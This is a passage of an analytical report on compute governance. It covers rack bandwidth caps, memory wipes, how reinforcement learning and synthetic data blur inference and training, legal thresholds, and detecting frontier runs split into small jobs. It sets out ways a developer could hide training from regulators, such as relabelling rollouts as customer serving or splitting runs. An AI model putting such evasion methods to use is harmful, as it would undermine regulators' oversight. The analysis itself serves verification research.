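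The choice of cap matters a lot if low-communication training works at frontier scale. A 32-bit update for a trillion-parameter model is 4 TB, or about 27 GB if a developer could compress it as much as Covenant-72B's. Suppose each step takes 10 seconds and the replicas exchange updates every 30 steps, or five minutes of computing. With a cap of 10 MB a second, sending the compressed update takes another 46 minutes, so the run takes about ten times as long as it would without the delay. The table repeats the calculation for the other caps.

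| Limit per rack | Time to send a full 1 TB gradient | Time to send a compressed 27 GB update | Slowdown with compressed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 KB/s** | 116 days | 3.2 days | About 900 times |
| **1 MB/s** | 12 days | 7.6 hours | About 90 times |
| **10 MB/s** | 28 hours | 46 minutes | About 10 times |
| **125 MB/s** | 2.2 hours | 3.7 minutes | About 1.7 times |

The illustrative 29-day run would take almost ten months at 10 MB a second, but about 50 days at 125 MB a second. These estimates leave out the efficiency lost by averaging many replicas. If averaging wasted half the computation, the ten-month run would take about 19 months, and at the 15 percent efficiency in Rahman's simulation it would take more than five years. The table also assumes that each rack receives one combined update. If each rack had to receive a separate update from every other rack, the delay could be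 much longer.

Rahman finds a smaller penalty at almost the same speed. With links of 100 megabits (12.5 MB) a second, reaching 10^25 operations costs about three times as much as in a single cluster. But that simulation uses groups of at most 16 H100s. A rack equivalent to 100 H100s, capped at 10 MB a second, has about an eighth as much bandwidth for the same amount of computing, so a speed limit means little without knowing how many chips share the link.

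Lucid Computing expects a much larger slowdown from its gigabit cap, at least 350 times. The estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis and applies to a different case, in which a company tries to train a model ten times as large as the one its racks are serving. In Lucid's example, a rack with 13.5 TB of GPU memory serves a 6-trillion-parameter model. Training a 60-trillion-parameter model would take 480 to 960 TB, depending on the number formats, so a single copy would need 36 to 71 racks. Those racks would have to exchange data continually within each training step, and DiLoCo doesn't remove that traffic. Lucid would also send requests to racks at random to make it harder for one rack to pass work to another.

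The memory argument is much weaker for models of the size a company already serves. By the usual convention, training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 TB of memory, slightly more than Lucid's rack holds. The more compact formats described earlier would reduce that to 9 or 10 TB. A replica could then fit inside one rack and use the fast connections there, which the cap doesn't limit.

A cap would also change how a company serves its customers. Lucid would restrict a rack to answering inference requests, with web searches, code execution and other tools running elsewhere. Developers could probably adapt ordinary text services fairly easily, but work that needs interactive debugging or direct access to large datasets would have to run elsewhere too. Models that process video or watch a computer screen would need a higher limit on incoming data, which would also let updates to a hidden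 model arrive faster.

### What wiping memory adds

With low-communication training, a rack can accumulate a lot of learning between exchanges, but a memory wipe deletes it. After the wipe, a verifier could let the company reload an approved model through a fast channel and require everything else to come in through the capped link. The company would then have to send every difference between the hidden model and the approved one through that link, rather than only its latest update. After months of training, those differences could amount to nearly all of the hidden model's weights.

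If a daily wipe took 43 minutes, or 3 percent of the day, about 840 GB could enter a rack in the remaining time at 10 MB a second. A trillion one-byte weights take up 1 TB, so the rack would not finish reloading the hidden model before the next wipe and could never train it. The company could reload the model faster if it managed to compress the difference between the two models.

The 43-minute figure comes from *Memory Wipes*, a report on early experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design. Like the memory test by Monfared and colleagues, its method fills the memory with known data and times the machine's answers, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the operator's hardware. In Amodo's version, the verifier sends only a random starting value, from which the machine calculates a long series of numbers, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly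 chosen locations, and the machine has about a millisecond to reply, which is enough time to look up a number but not to recalculate it.

Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and wiped more than 1.9 GB of its 2 GB of memory, as well as an attached drive. It then measured how fast a server with H200 GPUs could calculate the numbers and scaled the result up to one tray of a GB200 rack. The published figure corrects an earlier calculation that left out part of the security requirement.

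Disks are much slower to overwrite. Amodo Design's test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 MB a second but averaged about 160 over a full write, so 1 TB took roughly an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, overwriting a GB200 system with 15 TB of disk storage could take more than 24 hours. This estimate is extrapolated from one drive, not measured on a rack, and writing to several drives in parallel might be much faster. Amodo Design is also considering data centres that keep storage away from the racks.

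If a wipe took 24 hours, wiping daily would leave no time for work. Wiping weekly would take up a seventh of the rack's time. In the other six days, about 5 TB could enter at 10 MB a second, enough to reload the hidden trillion-parameter model several times.

A wipe also has to cover every device at once, because the operator could otherwise move data from one to another. It always misses some memory, since the operating system and drivers have to stay somewhere while it runs. Amodo Design thinks it can reduce this to less than 1 GiB in total by using a very small version of Linux, but it hasn't worked out how to include the GPU drivers. Solid-state drives also have spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach.

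Even small gaps in a memory wipe matter because a useful model can be small. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives the example of a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 GB each, where a 1 GB model would occupy only 0.005 percent of the memory, and concludes that a wipe would have to cover more than 99.99 percent. It also recommends wiping every few minutes, because developers might find ways to divide a model into smaller pieces that reload quickly. Amodo Design's method is still far too slow to wipe memory that often.

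*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats wiping as an extra defence alongside devices that record network traffic for a verifier to check by replay. A verifier can't confirm from a cap or a wipe alone that the tokens leaving a rack came from the approved model.

At a frontier company, these restrictions would suit only the clusters it says it uses for serving, evaluation or data generation. They would make it much harder to pass off training a large model from scratch as one of those uses. They would affect reinforcement learning less, because racks with slow links can still generate rollouts for a separate learner to train on.

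## Where generation ends and training begins

A company that passes off an ordinary training run as synthetic data generation has to write a false record, and the physical evidence described so far applies to this disguise much as it does to the others. The harder case needs no false record, because the chips really do run a model with fixed weights and produce text, and a probe on every power cable would confirm it. The company then sends the text to a smaller group of machines, which train a model on it.

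This case matters more as companies use more computation to run models. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects on governance depend on whether companies use the extra inference mainly for outside users or inside their own training programmes. A chip does the same calculations in both cases, and the work is part of training only if its output is used to train a model.

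AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, projects that synthetic data generation will use 20 percent of a leading company's computing. At a site the size of Colossus 2, that share would be 110,000 chips, or 9.9 million chip-days over three months. The illustrative run of 10^26 operations needs 2.9 million chip-days, less than a third of that.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

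Reinforcement learning joins generation and training most closely. A typical pipeline repeats four steps:

1. Generators, which are inference servers holding a copy of the current model, take a batch of tasks, such as maths problems or faulty programs to repair, and produce several rollouts for each.
2. Graders score the rollouts. A grader may be a program that checks the answer, or another language model that reads the attempt, in which case grading is inference too.
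3. A learner runs the scored rollouts forward and backward through the model and updates the weights.
4. The learner sends the new weights to the generators, which start on the next batch.

In one common method, the learner compares each attempt with the others at the same task. In its simplest form, the calculation is

A_i = r_i − r̄,

where r_i is the score of attempt i and r̄ is the average score for that task. The update makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts solve a problem, each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every A is zero and the learner gets nothing from them. A company may therefore generate far more text than it trains on.

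Small systems often alternate between generating and learning on the same chips. In larger systems, the generators and the learner can run at the same time on separate machines, with the generators using slightly outdated weights so that neither has to wait for the other. The generators then never run a backward pass, but they need new weights from time to time.

### Most of the chips may only generate

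If the learner trains on every token the generators produce, generation accounts for 25 percent of the operations, because generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. But decoding usually uses chips less efficiently. If the generators achieve only a quarter of the learner's operations per second, their 2 units take as long as 8 would on the learner, and generation uses 8/14, or 57 percent, of the chip time.

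When the learner uses only a fraction f of the tokens, the shares become

share of operations = 2 / (2 + 6f)

share of chip time = 8 / (8 + 6f)

with the same fourfold difference in efficiency.

| Share of generated tokens that the learner uses | Generation's share of operations | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 25% | 57% |
| **A quarter** | 57% | 84% |
| **A tenth** | 77% | 93% |

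These figures leave out graders and the reading of long prompts. The learner may also need an extra forward pass to compute the current model's probability for each token. The fourfold difference is an assumption too, and it could be much larger or smaller depending on how many conversations the generators decode at once. But the general result fits the experience reported in *What Broke & Why*, where generating rollouts takes most of the running time.

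At frontier scale, the bottom row of the table would be a trillion-parameter model that generates 50 trillion tokens, which takes 10^26 operations, and trains on 5 trillion of them, which takes another 3 × 10^25. If each GPU performs 10^14 operations a second when generating and 4 × 10^14 when training, the run needs about 12.4 million GPU-days. It would take four months on 100,000 H100s, with roughly 93,000 generating and 7,000 training throughout.

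An inspector who correctly identified what every chip was doing would classify 93 percent of this cluster as inference. The 7,000 learner chips would make up 1.3 percent of the chips at Colossus 2. Inspectors using the methods described earlier might find them at a site with no other training, but at a frontier company a job of that size could pass for an experiment.

The learner could also be in a different building, because text takes up little space. At 4 bytes a token, all 50 trillion tokens come to 200 TB. Together, the generators would produce about 19 MB a second, or roughly 20 KB a second for every 100 chips, which is well below even the strictest of the proposed network caps. Sending updated weights back to the generators is harder, because each new copy is about 1 TB at one byte per weight.

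### Rollouts, synthetic data, distillation and evaluation

A company can train a model on generated text without such a tight loop. In synthetic data generation, a finished model might write textbook explanations, worked solutions or practice conversations, which the company filters and stores for a later training run. The generating model's weights don't change, and weeks or months may pass before the company trains any model on the stored text.

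In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher" model. The company may keep only the teacher's answers, or also the probabilities it gave to alternative tokens. Generating this output can take more compute than training the student. A trillion-parameter teacher needs 10^25 operations to generate 5 trillion tokens, while training a 100-billion-parameter student on those tokens takes 3 × 10^24, less than a third as many.

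Evaluation is the least settled case. A company might test a new model on thousands of programming problems and store the transcripts and scores. Months later, a researcher might fine-tune another model on the successful attempts. Recording the test as "evaluation" was accurate at the time, but the test has since supplied training data. The same can happen with customer serving if the company keeps conversations and later trains on the ones that users rated highly.

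| Work | What the company keeps | Which model learns | When it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rollouts** | Attempts and their scores | The model that made them | Usually within minutes or hours |
| **Synthetic data** | Filtered text | Usually a later model | Often weeks or months later |
| **Distillation** | A teacher's answers, sometimes with probabilities | A student, usually smaller | During generation or afterwards |
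| **Evaluation reused for training** | Transcripts and scores | Any later model | Whenever someone decides to reuse them |

A label given to a job when it starts therefore can't show whether the job was part of training. To keep its labels accurate, a company would have to update its records whenever it reused old output. If it wanted to hide training, it could say that it had not yet decided what to do with the text.

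### What could still tell them apart

Some differences remain, but power readings and chip counters are poor ways to detect them. Chips generating text draw much the same power whether the text goes to a customer, a test report or a model in training.

Changes to the generators' weights are one possible sign of reinforcement learning, which updates the weights repeatedly during a job, whereas a model writing synthetic data usually stays fixed. A verifier could compare hashes of the weights at different times without seeing the weights themselves. A network monitor might also detect about a terabyte of data arriving at regular intervals. But a company that tests successive checkpoints from a declared training run would load new weights just as regularly.

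The flow of output to a learner is a more direct sign of training. If generators send rollouts straight to a training cluster, a network monitor could record the connection. If they save the rollouts to a shared disk first, there is no direct connection to record. A verifier then needs the storage system's access records to learn which job read the files, and people can copy or rename them before that job runs.

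Scores and repeated tasks are useful mainly alongside the other signs, since an ordinary evaluation produces both. Testers often give a model the same problem many times to get a reliable average. A verifier needs the prompts, or hashes of them, to detect the repetition.

| Sign | What it may indicate | Innocent source of the same sign | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights change between batches** | Reinforcement learning | Tests of successive checkpoints | Hashes of the weights; possibly network volumes |
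| **Output reaches a learner** | Any of the four kinds of work in the previous table | Copying for backup or safety review | Network destinations, storage records |
| **Scores kept with full transcripts** | Reinforcement learning or later fine-tuning | Ordinary evaluation | Job records and files |
| **Many attempts at the same task** | Reinforcement learning | Repeated tests for a reliable average | Prompts or their hashes |

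The company controls most of this evidence. Safety staff with access to the storage system could follow a dataset from the job that wrote it to the job that read it. An outside auditor would need the company's permission, and the prompts may include trade secrets or private conversations.

It may be easier to start with the model being trained and trace its data backwards. Every declared training run should have a list of its data, and every generated dataset on that list should have a record of the model and job that produced it. Adding up those jobs would give the computation behind the finished model, whatever label each job had when it ran. Generated data that appears on no list would then need an explanation, though the developer could often truthfully say that it hasn't used the data yet. This approach also depends on finding the training run, because an undeclared run would supply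 no list.

### What the law counts as training

The EU's AI Act counts more than weight updates as training computation. A recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, includes computation used in activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties by themselves.

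This wording determines whether the distillation example crosses the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The student's own training takes 3 × 10^24 operations, but the total is 1.3 × 10^25 when the teacher's generation is included. A company that left out the teacher's work could stay below the threshold without hiding any chips.

Under this wording, whether computation counts also depends on its purpose. Generating text for a training set plainly counts. Read literally, the wording does not seem to cover running a test to measure a model, even if the company later trains on the transcripts. Someone would then have to decide whether the change of purpose means the earlier computation should be added to the total.

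California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can build on). The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. Compute for rollouts seems to count, since reinforcement learning can't happen without them. It's less clear whether the total includes compute that a separate model used to write text before the run began.

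In the four-month example, a company that counted only the learner would report 3 × 10^25 operations, and one that also counted the generators would report 1.3 × 10^26. Only the second total exceeds California's threshold, and neither includes the compute used to train the model originally.

Companies have some influence over how regulators answer these questions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches of development. It warns that such rules would let developers omit substantial parts of development from oversight. A similar exclusion for discarded rollouts would leave nine tenths of the generation in the four-month example uncounted.

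*Practical Principles* also treats several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. Without this rule, one affiliate could generate data, another could train on it, and each could report only its own share.

The same difficulty arises with treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above a limit such as 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Under this plan, monitors would first establish whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones. Synthetic data generation complicates that check because it runs existing AIs to help train new ones.

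Suppose the trillion-parameter teacher wrote its 5 trillion tokens for a student with only 10 billion parameters. Training the student would take 3 × 10^23 operations, which the agreement could permit with approval. Generating the data would take 10^25, ten times the threshold for a ban. The run would therefore be banned only if the teacher's operations counted toward its total. Scher and colleagues would also give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and have them check that any approved training uses only permitted methods, so the inspectors could at least ask where the data came from.

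Even with a complete count of operations, a threshold can miss an important training run, because a later stage of training can improve a model a lot with little computation. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that are now old: GPT-4o, and o1, which was an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind these gains used little additional computation, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have barely changed the results.

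### A budget for customers and a budget for research

A regulator could avoid judging individual runs by limiting the share of computing a company devotes to research and training. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project tentatively suggests that frontier companies should use 80 percent of their computing budgets to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training, and guesses that the change would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 percent.

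*Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, a commentator's quickly written post, gives a similar starting point. It cites Epoch AI's finding that inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024, and estimates that the share is now around half or higher. It also argues that the companies would prefer not to keep raising the share, because they serve today's models partly to pay for training better ones. If so, an 80 percent requirement would go against what they most want to do with their chips.

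IFP, a think tank, has a conditional version in which policy would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to other work, such as inference and new applications, if automated AI research passed a threshold of serious risk.

Kokotajlo calls his rule "relatively easy to enforce" because a government would need only a coarse view of what the data centres were doing. That may be true of a limit that separates training from inference, but his separates serving customers from research. Rollouts, evaluations and synthetic data generation are both inference and research, and so is much of the work that a company's own engineers give to its models. An inspector who found that 80 percent of the chips were running inference would not know how many of those chips were serving customers.

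Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel such work. At a site with 550,000 chips, cutting research from half the capacity to a fifth would mean moving 165,000 chips to customers. A company could instead keep those chips on research and record their rollouts as serving. With generation taking 93 percent of reinforcement learning's chip time, as in the four-month example, the company could continue all its research this way if reinforcement learning occupied about 65 percent of its original research chips. And if synthetic data generation took 20 percent of a company's computing, as AI 2027 forecasts, that alone would use up the research allowance.

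Relabelling on that scale would be hard to hide from someone with access to the accounts. Customers leave bills, payments and usage records, so 165,000 chips without customers would be a large discrepancy. Free users are harder to check because they don't pay, but the company should still be able to show that they exist. A regulator could also reverse the burden of proof by treating all computing as research unless the company can connect it to an outside customer. The label on a job, whether evaluation, synthetic data or rollouts, would then matter much less.

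A single hidden run would be much harder to find this way, because the accounts could easily be wrong by the 6 percent or so that the illustrative run needs at Colossus 2. The run might even fit within the budget, so the company would not need to hide it. Epoch AI finds that final training runs are only a small share of research computing spend at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company limited to 20 percent could cut experiments to make room for its final run, so a budget can slow research without preventing any particular model.

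The budget also needs a specified unit, since an activity's share can depend on whether it is measured in operations, money or chip time. Epoch AI notes that research may perform fewer operations than final training for the same money, because it uses the chips less efficiently. In the four-month example, generation accounts for 77 percent of operations but 93 percent of chip time. Companies would have a reason to favour whichever measure made their research look smaller.

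Plan A would publish the activity of frontier training centres, including their methods, but keep centres that serve customers private. This would give companies a second motive to record rollouts as customer serving. Besides saving research allowance, they would hide their tasks, graders and results from competitors.

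## Could a frontier run be split among many small jobs?

When a company records a large run as many small experiments, each job is still a training job, and the records hide only that the jobs are parts of one run. An auditor's chance of noticing depends on what a cluster's job list normally looks like and on what the jobs in a split run have to share with each other.

### What ordinary job lists look like

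Large clusters use a scheduler, a program that queues jobs, assigns them chips, and logs when each job started, how many chips it held and how it ended. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyses six months of such logs from 2023, taken from Seren and Kalos, two Shanghai AI Laboratory clusters with 4,704 A100 GPUs in total. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months and 4 million jobs on two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) provides a much smaller record, from an 800-GPU Japanese cluster on which one project adapted models with about 70 billion parameters to medicine in early 2025.

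| Cluster | Kind of job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kalos** | Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| **Kalos** | Pretraining (the long first stage of training) | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| **Seren** | Pretraining | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| **Meta's two clusters** | Smaller than one 8-GPU server | Over 90% | Under 10% |
| **Meta's two clusters** | About 4,000 GPUs | Under 1% | 12% |
| **SAKURAONE** | 1 to 4 servers | 86.4% | 4.6% |
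| **SAKURAONE** | 17 servers or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |

In all these records, most jobs are small, but a few large ones use most of the chip time. Splitting a frontier run into small jobs would give small jobs an unusually large share of chip time, at least on clusters like these. But Epoch AI's figures on research spending suggest that experiments take up a much larger share of chip time at some frontier companies than they did on Kalos.

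The Shanghai researchers sorted jobs into types partly by job name. That is reasonable for records nobody has tried to falsify, but someone hiding a run would choose the names.

Large jobs that never finish are also less suspicious than they seem, because they are common. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5 percent of GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers often deliberately set too many training steps and stop the job when the model no longer improves. On the Shanghai clusters, completed jobs used only 20 to 30 percent of GPU resources. An auditor who questioned every large unfinished job would therefore have to examine most of the cluster's work.

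Even a run that no one is trying to hide appears in the records as several jobs. Meta's scheduler stopped any job after seven days, and could interrupt one after two hours to make room for more urgent work. Hardware failures add many more breaks. Kokolis and colleagues project from observed failure rates that a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail about every 1.8 hours. At the same rate per chip, the illustrative run on 100,000 chips would fail about every 18 minutes, or more than 2,000 times in 29 days, although newer training systems can continue through some failures. Kokolis and colleagues therefore group related scheduler jobs into a "job run" before they measure its progress. An auditor looking for a hidden run would have to do the same grouping without the company's help.

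### Why small runs don't add up

In its simplest form, a training step is

w_(t+1) = w_t − η × g(w_t),

where w_t is the model's weights after t steps, g is the gradient for the next batch of text, and η sets the size of the change. The gradient depends on the current weights, so nobody can compute step 1,001 before step 1,000 has finished.

The illustrative run has about 1.7 million steps. If a company split it into 1,000 jobs of 1,700 steps and started each job with fresh weights, it would end up with 1,000 barely trained models, each with 17 billion tokens of training. Averaging their weights wouldn't help, because models that start from different random weights store what they learn in different places. A company can use small experiments to learn how to train a large model, but it would still have to train that model separately.

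To produce one model, the jobs must either pass the weights from one to the next or exchange updates while they run. The table shows what that means for a run of 10^26 operations.

| Division of the work | Size of each job | What the jobs share | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short jobs in sequence** | 100,000 chips for 42 minutes | A full checkpoint after each job | 29 days |
| **Small jobs in sequence** | 1,000 chips | A full checkpoint after each job | About 8 years |
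| **Small jobs side by side** | 1,000 chips for the whole run | Updates throughout | 29 days or more |
| **Independent small jobs** | 1,000 chips for 29 days | Nothing | Never produces the model |

Short jobs that each use 100,000 chips would still stand out in any list sorted by chip count. Running 1,000-chip jobs one after another would take far too long. A company in a hurry would therefore have to run many small jobs at the same time, which is practical only if training works at this scale when groups of chips rarely exchange data.

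Memory also limits how small the pieces can be. The trillion-parameter model's 16 TB of training state takes at least 200 H100s to store, before counting activations. More compact number formats and newer chips might reduce that to around 50. If a piece were smaller, its chips would have to exchange intermediate results with other jobs within every step. The pieces therefore couldn't easily pass for the single-server jobs that make up most of the list, and would have to look like medium-sized experiments, which are much less common.

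### What the pieces leave behind

A job that continues earlier training has to load the optimizer's state as well as the weights, about 12 TB for the trillion-parameter model, and save a new version before it ends. An evaluation job loads finished weights, about 2 TB at 16-bit precision, and writes scores and transcripts. If a company records a job as evaluation but the job writes a file as large as a training checkpoint, the auditor has a good reason to ask what is in the file.

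File sizes are only a rough guide. Konishi and colleagues planned storage for a 70-billion-parameter training job that saves several terabytes every hour, although 12 bytes per parameter comes to only 0.84 TB. An auditor would learn more from how the sizes recur and which job reads each file next.

Evaluation jobs also use their GPUs less steadily than training jobs. When the Shanghai researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, loading and preparation took 29.5 percent of the job's time. The GPU then sat idle for the last 19 percent while other processors checked the programs the model had written. Thousands of supposed evaluation jobs that kept their GPUs busy throughout would look unusual by comparison. But *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* also describes a scheduling system that removes much of the idle time and finishes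 a set of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast, so steady use could simply be the result of better scheduling.

The most useful evidence is probably which earlier job's weights each job started from. The Shanghai researchers charted the training of two models, with 104 and 123 billion parameters, using the start time, end time, first step and last step of every job in the logs. When one job ends near step 40,000 and another resumes there, they are very likely parts of the same run. A company could falsify the step numbers, but the later job would still need the earlier job's weights. Someone with access to the files could compare the weights, since neighbouring checkpoints from one run resemble each other far more than two separately trained models do.

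Shared ancestry is normal, however. A company may fine-tune hundreds of experimental models from one base model, and all of them will be related. An auditor could separate these families from a hidden run by adding up the computation along each line of descent:

total for a model = operations in its own job + total for the model it started from.

If a base model took 10^25 operations and the company makes 1,000 variants of it, using 10^23 operations for each, every variant has a total of 1.01 × 10^25. If the company instead trains a model from scratch in a chain of 1,000 jobs of 10^23, each starting where the last one stopped, the final model has a total of 10^26, although no single job used more than 10^23. For jobs that run side by side and merge their updates, the auditor would have to add the totals of all the jobs, counting any earlier model they share only once.

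This calculation needs a reliable record of which file each job loaded. Scheduler logs like those used in the Shanghai study give a job's times, resources, final status and working directory. These may not be enough to identify the file without the storage system's access records.

Jobs that depend on one another may also start and stop together. In ordinary training, the scheduler assigns all of a job's chips at once, and a single failure can stop the whole job. If one run is spread across 100 jobs that exchange updates, a failure in one may hold up the other 99. But unrelated jobs sometimes stop together too. At Meta, one 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, and its restarts interrupted lower-priority jobs a total of 548 times. Newer methods that let groups of chips exchange updates at different times will weaken this sign of a split run.

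An automatic search for related jobs would need a very low false-alarm rate. Meta's larger cluster received about 7,200 jobs a day, or 209,000 in 29 days, which makes nearly 22 billion possible pairs. A test that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 22,000 false links. The auditor could look only at larger jobs, because memory requirements set a minimum size for the pieces of a split run. If larger jobs made up 3.3 percent of the total, as on SAKURAONE, there would be 24 million pairs and about 24 false links, which a small team could check by hand.

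### A tenth of a million chips

Suppose a company owns a million H100-equivalent chips. The illustrative run needs 100,000 of them, or 10 percent of the company's capacity, for 29 days.

A hidden run might fit into capacity the company isn't using. Two of Meta's clusters were 83 and 85 percent occupied on average, though Kokolis and colleagues describe them as fully loaded. If the million-chip company had the same gaps, 150,000 to 170,000 of its chips would have no job assigned at a typical moment. A hidden run on those chips would use power that the job records don't explain. Recording the run as experiments or another kind of work would explain the power use, but it would also increase the recorded total for that category.

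If this company split its computing about evenly between serving and research, as the earlier estimates suggest frontier companies do, it would have 500,000 research chips. The next table applies the shares from the published records to those chips and adds the hidden run on top.

| Work that the hidden run would join | Usual share of research chip time | Usual number of chips | Total with the hidden run |
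|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation, as on Kalos** | 0.8% | 4,000 | 26 times the usual |
| **Jobs on 1 to 4 servers, as on SAKURAONE** | 4.6% | 23,000 | 5 times |
| **Jobs under 256 GPUs, as on Meta's larger cluster** | Under 34% | Under 170,000 | At least 1.6 times |
| **Cancelled jobs, as on SAKURAONE** | 73.5% | 368,000 | 1.3 times |

On these figures, an evaluation sweep is very poor cover for a frontier run, and a broad category such as medium-sized experiments is much better. The evaluation figure is probably out of date, because Kalos ran short tests in 2023 and testing a model that works on long tasks takes far more computation. If evaluation now took 10 percent of research chips, the hidden run would triple the apparent computation for evaluation instead of multiplying it by 26.

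A 1.6-fold increase would be suspicious only if the category were normally steady. None of the three studies covers customer serving or shows how a frontier company's mix of work varies from month to month, but Konishi and colleagues show that the mix can change within weeks. Jobs on 17 to 32 servers were common from mid-January to early March 2025, while jobs on 3 to 16 servers became more frequent from mid-February, as the project moved from general training to fine-tuning. A company that had just finished a large declared run might see a similar rise in medium-sized jobs for ordinary reasons.

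### Splitting a run among cloud providers

The published work on splitting mostly concerns cloud customers who want to stay below a reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer might have to spread a run over more than ten providers to keep each part below it, and doubted that so many suitable providers existed. They also warned that providers would find it hard to combine their data.

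Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect a run split among smaller jobs. Providers would verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. A provider would first check whether a job could be training, based on its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. A job that exceeded the limit on any one of these would count as potential training. They suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the revoked US order, because a run might be split into many smaller jobs.

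The central body would then combine each customer's potential training jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total operations or combined speed passed a limit, someone would inspect the work. Seferis and Fist want the speed limit to be low enough that a run below it would take three or four years, by which time the model would be obsolete. A run of 10^26 operations spread over three years would average about 10^18 operations a second, which is some 2,600 H100s at the rate assumed for the illustrative run.

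Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can only add activity to a job: a customer can generate fake internet traffic but can't remove the operations that training needs. This is convincing for the number of operations but less so for the amount of data exchanged, which low-communication methods do reduce. Seferis and Fist considered methods that cut communication about 500-fold, tested on models of up to a billion parameters, and thought the remaining exchanges would still be large and regular enough to notice. Covenant-72B has since far exceeded both figures. Seferis and Fist have not tested their scheme on real job records, so its error rates are unknown.

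They acknowledge one failure case, which is training whose pieces need almost no contact. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model whose experts train separately and are then joined in a final round of fine-tuning. Researchers had tried this only far below frontier scale. The final job would have to load all the experts, so file-access records might still connect them.

Rahman, who studied a developer with many sites too small to register, recommends thresholds for both computing speed and memory, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection.

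The scheme also depends on each provider classifying the work on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari say that the defence "collapses" if customers can disguise training from their host. That is a little too strong for the version Seferis and Fist describe, because altering a job's power pattern doesn't change the count of chips and hours. But a test that flags every large or fast job will also flag a lot of serving and scientific computing, so a reliable classifier still matters a great deal for working out which flagged jobs are training.

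### From cloud customers to teams in one company

Splitting a run is in some ways easier inside a single company, where one scheduler and one storage system may cover every team, so the jobs can share data without competitors having to cooperate. But teams also have something like customer accounts. At Meta, each project had a limit on the number of GPUs its members could use, so somebody had to approve a large allocation. A run split among several teams would use up their limits, and other researchers might notice longer queues.

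Adding up the jobs is harder. If an auditor treated the whole company as one customer, a million chips would reach 10^26 operations every 2.9 days and set off the alarm each time. Treating each team as a customer would miss a run split among teams. To find such a run, the auditor would have to add up the jobs that share weights, regardless of team, which requires the file records and network data described above.

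A cloud provider also has its own reason to count a customer's chips correctly, because it bills for their use. Managers hiding a run inside their own company have no such reason, and they might be able to change project names or choose which jobs the auditor sees.

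## Does checking declared work catch what classifiers miss?

A company's own job records are weak evidence of what its chips were doing, but they commit the company to a claim that a verifier can test. If the company records that a cluster served customers on Tuesday afternoon, the verifier only has to decide whether the activity matched the declared serving, not whether it looked like training.

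*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* explains that hidden work has to resemble one particular declared job, not just look unlike training. New disguises, which are the classifiers' weak point, should therefore be less of a problem when checking declared work.

In exchange, the operator has to declare every workload. Permitted work at a large company is so varied that unusual behaviour is hard to define, but under this rule any undeclared workload is an anomaly.

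### Comparing the current with a recording

Tom Kimpson, the first author of both power-meter studies, tested a signature check on a single H200. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the GPU's supply current with a Rogowski coil, the kind of probe Gargiulo and Kulp used. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. Other recordings covered undisguised training, non-AI computation and five types of disguise: training that took turns with inference, training that ran beside it, irregular timing, padding and a lowered power limit.

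The software cut the recordings into five-second windows and summarised the shape of the current in each with 25 numbers. An isolation forest, which is a set of decision trees with random splits, then scored each window as more unusual the fewer splits were needed to separate it from the rest. Kimpson fitted the forest only to recordings of decode, prefill and idle. He then used a second set of recordings, of decode and idle, to choose a score threshold that 5 percent of their windows exceeded. The two sets together form the reference.

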